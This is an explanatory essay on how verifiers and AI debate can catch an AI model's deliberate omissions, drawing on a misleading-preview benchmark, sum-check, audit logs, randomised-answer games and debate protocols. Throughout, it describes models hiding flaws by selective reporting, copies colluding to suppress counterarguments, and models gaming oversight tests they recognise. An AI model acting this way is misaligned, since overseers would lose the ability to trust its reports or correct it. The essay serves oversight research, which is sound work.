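| Model | Misleading previews caught | False alarms |
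|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 58% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79% | 40% |
| OMGuard (8B) | 88% | 16% |

OMGuard, a small model trained from Qwen3-VL-8B, catches 88% of misleading previews, up from 42% before training. But training also made it raise more false alarms. If only one preview in twenty were misleading, more than three-quarters of OMGuard's warnings would be wrong.

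These rates would probably be lower on harder cases. Li and colleagues kept only previews on which two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, agreed, which excluded most borderline cases. The misleading previews also came from ordinary journalism, and nobody had chosen the omissions to evade a particular detector. Newer models may do better, but the test can't measure how well the two stronger models do, because their judgments were used as the labels.

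Using a model as the reader adds another risk. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that true evidence can lead language models to accept unsupported conclusions.

The models in the headline test could read the whole article, a large advantage over most verifiers. Most of the omissions were missing background, which a model could find by comparing the two texts. A verifier that receives five of twenty trial reports can't make that comparison unless the hospital, a public register or an opposing prover supplies the other fifteen.

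## Ways to make omissions detectable

A verifier that receives five accurate trial reports has nothing to reject, even if other trials were left out. Omissions become detectable if someone has to make a statement that is false whenever a trial is missing, because a sound verifier is good at rejecting false statements.

### Claims that nothing is missing

The direct way to get such a statement is to ask the model to add "there are no other flaws" to its report. A model that has hidden a flaw then has to lie, and if the verifier can check the claim, the soundness error limits how often the lie succeeds. The verifier usually can't check it because, as with the contract, a prover can't point to the absence of flaws the way it can point to a flaw.

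The model could make the more cautious claim that it *knows* of no other flaws. That claim is about the model, not the contract, so the verifier would have to determine what the model knows to check it.

When the question has an exact mathematical definition, an interactive exchange between prover and verifier can detect omissions better. The sum-check protocol, which comes from Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan's work on the permanent, lets a prover convince a verifier that a count is correct. Suppose a machine has two switches and overheats if at least one is on, and a model gives three dangerous settings as the full list. If the verifier can confirm that exactly three settings are dangerous, the list is complete.

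Write 1 for on and 0 for off. The expression

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

equals 1 for a dangerous setting and 0 for the safe one, so the model is claiming that the four values of g add up to 3. The protocol checks this as follows.

1. The prover leaves the first switch as an unknown, X, and adds up g for both positions of the second switch. This gives X + (X + 1 − X), so it sends X + 1.
2. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 2 = 3. It then draws a random number, say 5. At X = 5 the prover's expression equals 6, which is the new claim to check.
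3. The prover sets the first switch to 5, leaves the second as the unknown, and sends g(5, X) = 5 − 4X.
4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 6: 5 + 1 = 6. It draws another random number, say 7, at which the expression equals −23. Finally it works out g(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 for itself and accepts.

The verifier can expose a lie by evaluating the expression at numbers that aren't switch positions, such as 5. Suppose the model hides one dangerous setting and claims a total of 2 instead of 3. It can't send the true line, X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It might send 2X, which passes the first check because 0 + 2 = 2. But 2X and X + 1 are equal only at X = 1, so any other draw leaves the model defending a false number. If the verifier draws 5, the model has to defend 10 when the true value is 6. It might then send 7 − 4X, since 7 + 3 = 10. If the next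 draw is 7, this line gives −21, but the verifier computes −23 from the expression and rejects the claim. Choosing the lines more cleverly wouldn't help the model much, because each false line crosses the true one at no more than one point, and the lie survives only if the verifier happens to draw such a point.

With two switches, the verifier could try all four settings, but 40 switches have over a trillion. The protocol takes only 40 rounds for them. If the formula mentions each switch at most ten times and the verifier does its arithmetic modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, the probability that it accepts a false count is below one in a quadrillion. Unless the formula allows some shortcut, however, an honest prover has to go through all the settings. No computer could do that for 100 switches, so some true claims of absence will never get a proof.

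The last step also requires a formula to evaluate, and a lawyer's judgment doesn't provide one. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider it implausible that such methods will ever extend to human judgment, because someone would essentially have to read the code that implements that judgment. Even a perfect count covers only what the formula describes. If the formula omits that the machine also overheats when dust blocks the fan, counting switch settings won't reveal it.

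### Records that the prover can't edit

Another approach is to record every item before the prover has a reason to leave any out. A public register of trials does this if researchers have to enter each trial before they start it. Anyone can then use the register to refute a false claim that a list of trials is complete.

Such records could be easier to keep for AI agents than for people, because most of what an agent does already passes through a computer. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent doing quantitative social science. It shouldn't calculate statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then analyse the most surprising one, but its instructions may well omit this rule. Suppose it looks at 200 subgroups and the treatment has no effect in any of them. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten will look significant by chance, and the agent can report one of these with every number correct.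 But if the computer that holds the data logs every query, the reader can see the other 199 subgroups and apply a much stricter threshold, such as 0.025%.

This works only if the agent has no control over the log. It must not be able to run unlogged analyses on a private copy of the data or delete log entries afterwards. Deletion is the easier problem to address, because each entry can include a hash of the previous one. Anyone who kept a later hash can then detect that an earlier entry was removed.

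Someone also has to audit the record in both directions. An auditor who draws entries at random and compares them with the hospital's files will find false entries, but she won't find missing trials, because she can only draw trials that are in the register. To find those, she has to start from the hospital's records, for example by picking patients at random from the list of admissions and checking whether the trials they took part in are registered. She needs a list that the prover didn't write. As with other spot-checks, she will quickly notice if one trial in ten is missing, but probably not if only one is missing among thousands.

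Even a perfect log of a model's actions won't contain the flaws that the model detects in a program but doesn't act on. The model's written reasoning might mention them, but a model that deliberately leaves a flaw out of its report has the same incentive to leave it out of its reasoning.

### Taking choices away from the prover

The verifier can also guard against selective presentation by choosing which evidence the model must present. In the example of the hospital with twenty trials, the verifier could draw five trial numbers at random from the register and ask for those results. If three are positive and two negative, the odds that the treatment works are 1.75³ × 0.5² ≈ 1.34, a probability of 57%. The reader can take this figure at face value because the model didn't choose the trials. Full information would still give a better estimate (21%), but the error now comes from chance rather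 than manipulation. If the model withholds one of the five trials, the reader knows which one is missing and can count it as negative.

A fixed format also limits how the model can frame results. If a form requires survival at twelve months, the model can't give the three-month figure instead for a trial in which patients later relapsed. If it leaves the box empty, the omission is as easy to notice as a refusal to answer.

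A form covers only what its writer thought to include. If a questionnaire covers forty laws, the company may have broken another law that it leaves out. The writer can add a last box for "anything else that could change the decision", but an empty answer is another claim of absence.

For open-ended work, nobody can write a form that lists everything an answer must include. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, imagine asking a model which experiments to run next. A deceptive model could give sound advice but never mention what the researchers have overlooked. Each answer would look fine on its own, and the harm would come from repeating the omission. Pfau and Irving propose making the model choose at random among equally good answers, so that it can't leave out the same thing every time.

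One proposal is a game between two models, Alice and Bob. Bob picks a rule that labels some answers as evil, and Alice then answers without knowing the rule. If the rule doesn't label her answer as evil, she wins. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and isn't evil under his rule.

Suppose there are eight equally good research plans, four of which mention that the dataset is contaminated. If Alice always gives plan 3, which doesn't mention it, Bob can pick the rule "plan 3 is evil", offer plan 5 instead, and win every time. Her best strategy is to choose a plan at random, with equal probability, whatever she would privately prefer. Her plan then mentions the contamination half the time, and the chance that ten independent consultations all omit it is less than one in a thousand.

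The example assumes, as Pfau and Irving require, that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score. Even then, they guarantee a good answer only half the time, which is useful to a team that asks for advice every week but much less useful to someone deciding once whether to open a bridge. The randomness can also be in the wrong place, since a model can vary its wording endlessly and leave out the same fact in every version. Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express. This excludes arbitrary renamings of variables, which no short prompt can describe, but allows rules such as "mentions data quality". However, if Bob shares Alice's hidden aim, he may avoid picking the rules that would hurt her.

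Pfau and Irving reported no tests of the game, and commenters on their post were sceptical. One argued that a Bob who can label careless plans as evil can label careful ones as evil just as easily, so an Alice who would have been good every time might learn to be bad half the time. Pfau and Irving replied that rules describing harm aren't symmetric in this way, since an answer that satisfied many such rules at once would be visibly bad. Without an experiment, it's hard to say who is right.

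The same commenter had a simpler response to the research example. If the researchers would recognise the overlooked problem once someone mentioned it, they would also see that an answer mentioning it is better than one that doesn't when shown the two side by side. So they could sample several answers, compare them in pairs and reward the more complete answer in each pair. That seems right, but it helps only if at least one of the sampled answers mentions the problem.

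### Adding an opponent

If a model omits a fact, an opposing model can mention it. Economists worked out when this helps long before anyone proposed it for AI. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a decision maker who gets all her information from parties with a stake in the outcome, who can withhold facts but can't invent them. Competition between the parties isn't generally enough, because they may all want to hide the same thing. But if their interests are sufficiently opposed, even a decision maker who takes every report at face value can make the decision she would have made with full information.

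In the trials example, one model's goal is to convince the hospital that the treatment works, and it reports five positive trials. A naive reader then puts the probability that the treatment works at 94%. A second model, rewarded for lowering that number, reports the ten negative trials, and the reader's estimate drops to 1.6%. The first model now has a strong incentive to report the other five positive trials, which raises the estimate to 21%, the figure that the full record supports. The reader reaches this figure without having to ask how many trials there were or what the models' goals were.

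AI debate rewards an opponent for pointing out omissions, such as a missing trial, so nobody has to prove that nothing is missing. The verifier still has to judge whether an omission matters. Every report leaves out nearly everything, and an opponent rewarded for each missing fact would overwhelm the user, so it should be rewarded only when the fact would change the decision.

The verifier has very little to check when the opponent knows where the gap is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of debate in which one model writes out every step of a computation and the other either accepts the record or points to one step that doesn't follow. All parties know in advance which steps the record must contain, so the first model can't leave one out. For a computation with about a million steps, the verifier reads 23 bits: 20 to identify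 the step the opponent pointed to and three to check it.

They assume that both models have unlimited computing power, though, so an honest opponent always finds the error. If the opponent's computing power is limited, a prover could look for errors that the opponent can't find. Chen and colleagues' objection to debate also applies, since a judge learns of a gap only if one of the two models is able and willing to reveal it.

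### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, a way for a dishonest debater to exploit this. The debater splits a false claim into parts so that at least one must be false, but neither side can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments arose spontaneously in her experiments.

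Their example consists of claims of absence. Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten equally likely ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, a fast procedure that reveals that a number is composite without finding its factors. So he knows that Alice is lying about one of the ranges, but not about which. If he guesses, he is right one time in ten. Alice then splits the chosen range into ten more, and he has to guess again. After about 300 rounds he will almost certainly have lost, even though both of them knew all along that she was wrong. (In this case the judge could run the test too. Most arguments don't come with such a test.)

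Prover-estimator debate changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice splits her claim into parts.
2. Bob states how likely each part is to be true.
3. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the part she picked until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains reward in proportion to his error if she is right, and loses reward in proportion to it if she is wrong. Bob says that the number is certainly composite and that each of the ten ranges is 90% likely to contain no factor. These estimates are consistent because he expects exactly one of the ten claims to be false. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero. She would have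 done better to admit at the start that the number was composite, because she also gets a small reward when her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

But a dishonest Bob can use the same probabilities when the number really is prime. He is then completely wrong about the number but only ten percentage points off on each range. To make up for this, the protocol has to multiply the stakes by ten in every round. After 300 rounds, the smallest reward the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice is 10⁻³⁰¹ of the final stake, which is too small for any training process to detect.

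So the protocol is useful only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To reverse it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion is that nothing is missing, a single error can reverse it, so ρ is the number of places where something could have been missed. That is 10 for "none of these ten ranges contains a factor" and 1,000 for "none of the 1,000 clauses has a flaw".

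Stability matters only for completeness. Bob can still defeat a false argument if it is unstable, but an honest Alice also loses if her argument is unstable. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that introduced the protocol, was impressed by the theory but didn't think it solved her original examples. She noted that the stability requirement excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct.

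The theorem also requires the honest Alice to be able to answer every question that her argument leads to. Bob's success is measured as an average over many questions, so he may fail on a particular one. The work that the proof allows for finding his probabilities includes a factor that grows very fast with the number of parts, reaching about a billion for ten parts. The original version of the main theorem contained an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026 by changing the definition of stability.

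*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the only training experiment among these works. Training led either to strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or to debates that no longer conveyed any information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training. But they used models with a billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and rewarded Bob for accurate probabilities instead of for beating Alice, so the result is weak evidence about what a stronger pair would do.

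Li and colleagues have since removed some of these conditions with a simpler protocol. Alice commits to an answer for each part. She loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, favoring the parts that matter more. With ρ = 4 and three levels of argument, each run has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of catching a false claim, whatever Alice does. After 191 runs, the probability of catching her exceeds 95%. By comparison, if she splits each claim into 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each individual question.

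They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment only as a source of answers. For the contract, this again means asking the lawyer about nearly every clause. But this result assumes that Bob doesn't know where the flaw is and has to look for it by asking the lawyer. If he does know, he names the clause, and the lawyer reads one page. An opponent is therefore most valuable for omissions that the first model made on purpose, if the opponent knows what the first model knows.

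### How judges respond to a debate

Once an opponent has named the omission, the judge still has to take it into account. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether judges who start with a mistaken belief give it up. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

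The human part of the study covered 507 judgments in five experiments. In one experiment, a single model argued for one statement, which was sometimes the false one, and answered the judge's questions. The table compares this setup with debate and adds some results for model judges.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
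| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a belief, debate | 50.3% | 60.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a belief, debate | 52.3% | 50.8% | No |

In the last two rows, the researchers instructed the model to hold a general belief, which was true in half the cases. The study's title is too sweeping, because two of the models in the table clearly improved. The model judges had also often seen the relevant facts in training, so most began with high scores and little room to improve. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, ended up below the 50% it would have got by guessing.

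People started below chance, because many of them had false beliefs, and finished only a little above it. Letting groups vote, with more confident members' votes counting for more, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The groups were still wrong about a third of the time, which is too often for a hospital to rely on them.

The study is also only indirect evidence about omissions. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters their positions and measured whether judges picked the true statement. They didn't measure whether debaters brought up what their opponents had left out, and neither debater had information the other lacked. Earlier experiments they review more closely resemble the case of the hidden trials, because the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In those experiments, debate helped judges more than a single adviser did.

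### Two copies of the same model

The easiest way to get an opponent that knows what the first model knows is to use a copy of it. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving says the theory needs an assumption of this kind. If Bob, the opponent, is similar to Alice, the first model, and can see her context or her thoughts, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. But if Alice is much stronger or very different, she may find arguments he can't answer.

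But a copy is also likely to overlook what the original overlooked. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a report omits something important. If the opponent finds 90% of such omissions and doesn't object to the report, the chance that something is missing falls to about 4%. If it finds only half, the chance falls to 18%. And if it never finds omissions that the first model made by mistake, the lack of an objection is no evidence that there are none, and the chance of such an omission stays at 30%.

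Carro and colleagues' panels of model judges give some idea of how copies influence each other. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the correct view abandoned it after discussion in 25.8% of cases, while a judge who alone held the wrong view abandoned it in only 17.7%. With different models on the panel, the pattern reversed, and lone judges abandoned the correct view in 18.7% of cases and the wrong view in 25.8%. The researchers also gave the mixed panels different personas, so it isn't clear that using different models caused the improvement. The difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically significant with seven judges but not with three.

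A shared motive to hide a flaw is a worse problem than a shared blind spot. If both copies aim to have the user deploy a flawed program, Bob can see the flaw and not report it. Debate is supposed to prevent this by rewarding Bob when Alice loses, but training can only reinforce objections that Bob raises. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) describes debaters that avoid certain good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. Neither model then learns to use those counterarguments, and the debates look normal.

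Buhl and colleagues say that nobody currently knows how to rule this out. One of their suggestions is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward doesn't fall, that is some evidence that she was already playing as well as she could. The evidence is weak if Bob has the same reason to hold back, because he will also hold back in the extra training. The UK AI Security Institute lists the problem as open and suggests letting debaters propose extensions to answers that are correct but incomplete. Bob could then earn reward for pointing out an omission without having to show that Alice was wrong, but this would work only if the reward outweighed his reason to stay silent.

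A model from another developer is less likely to share Alice's blind spots or aims, but also less likely to know what she knows. Overseers can measure part of this trade-off by deleting an important result from a complete report, giving the report to several possible opponents and counting how many ask for the missing result. This test can rule out opponents that miss many planted omissions, but an opponent that finds them all may still miss others. People can plant only omissions they know about, and a model that would conceal a real flaw has an incentive to do well on a test it recognises.
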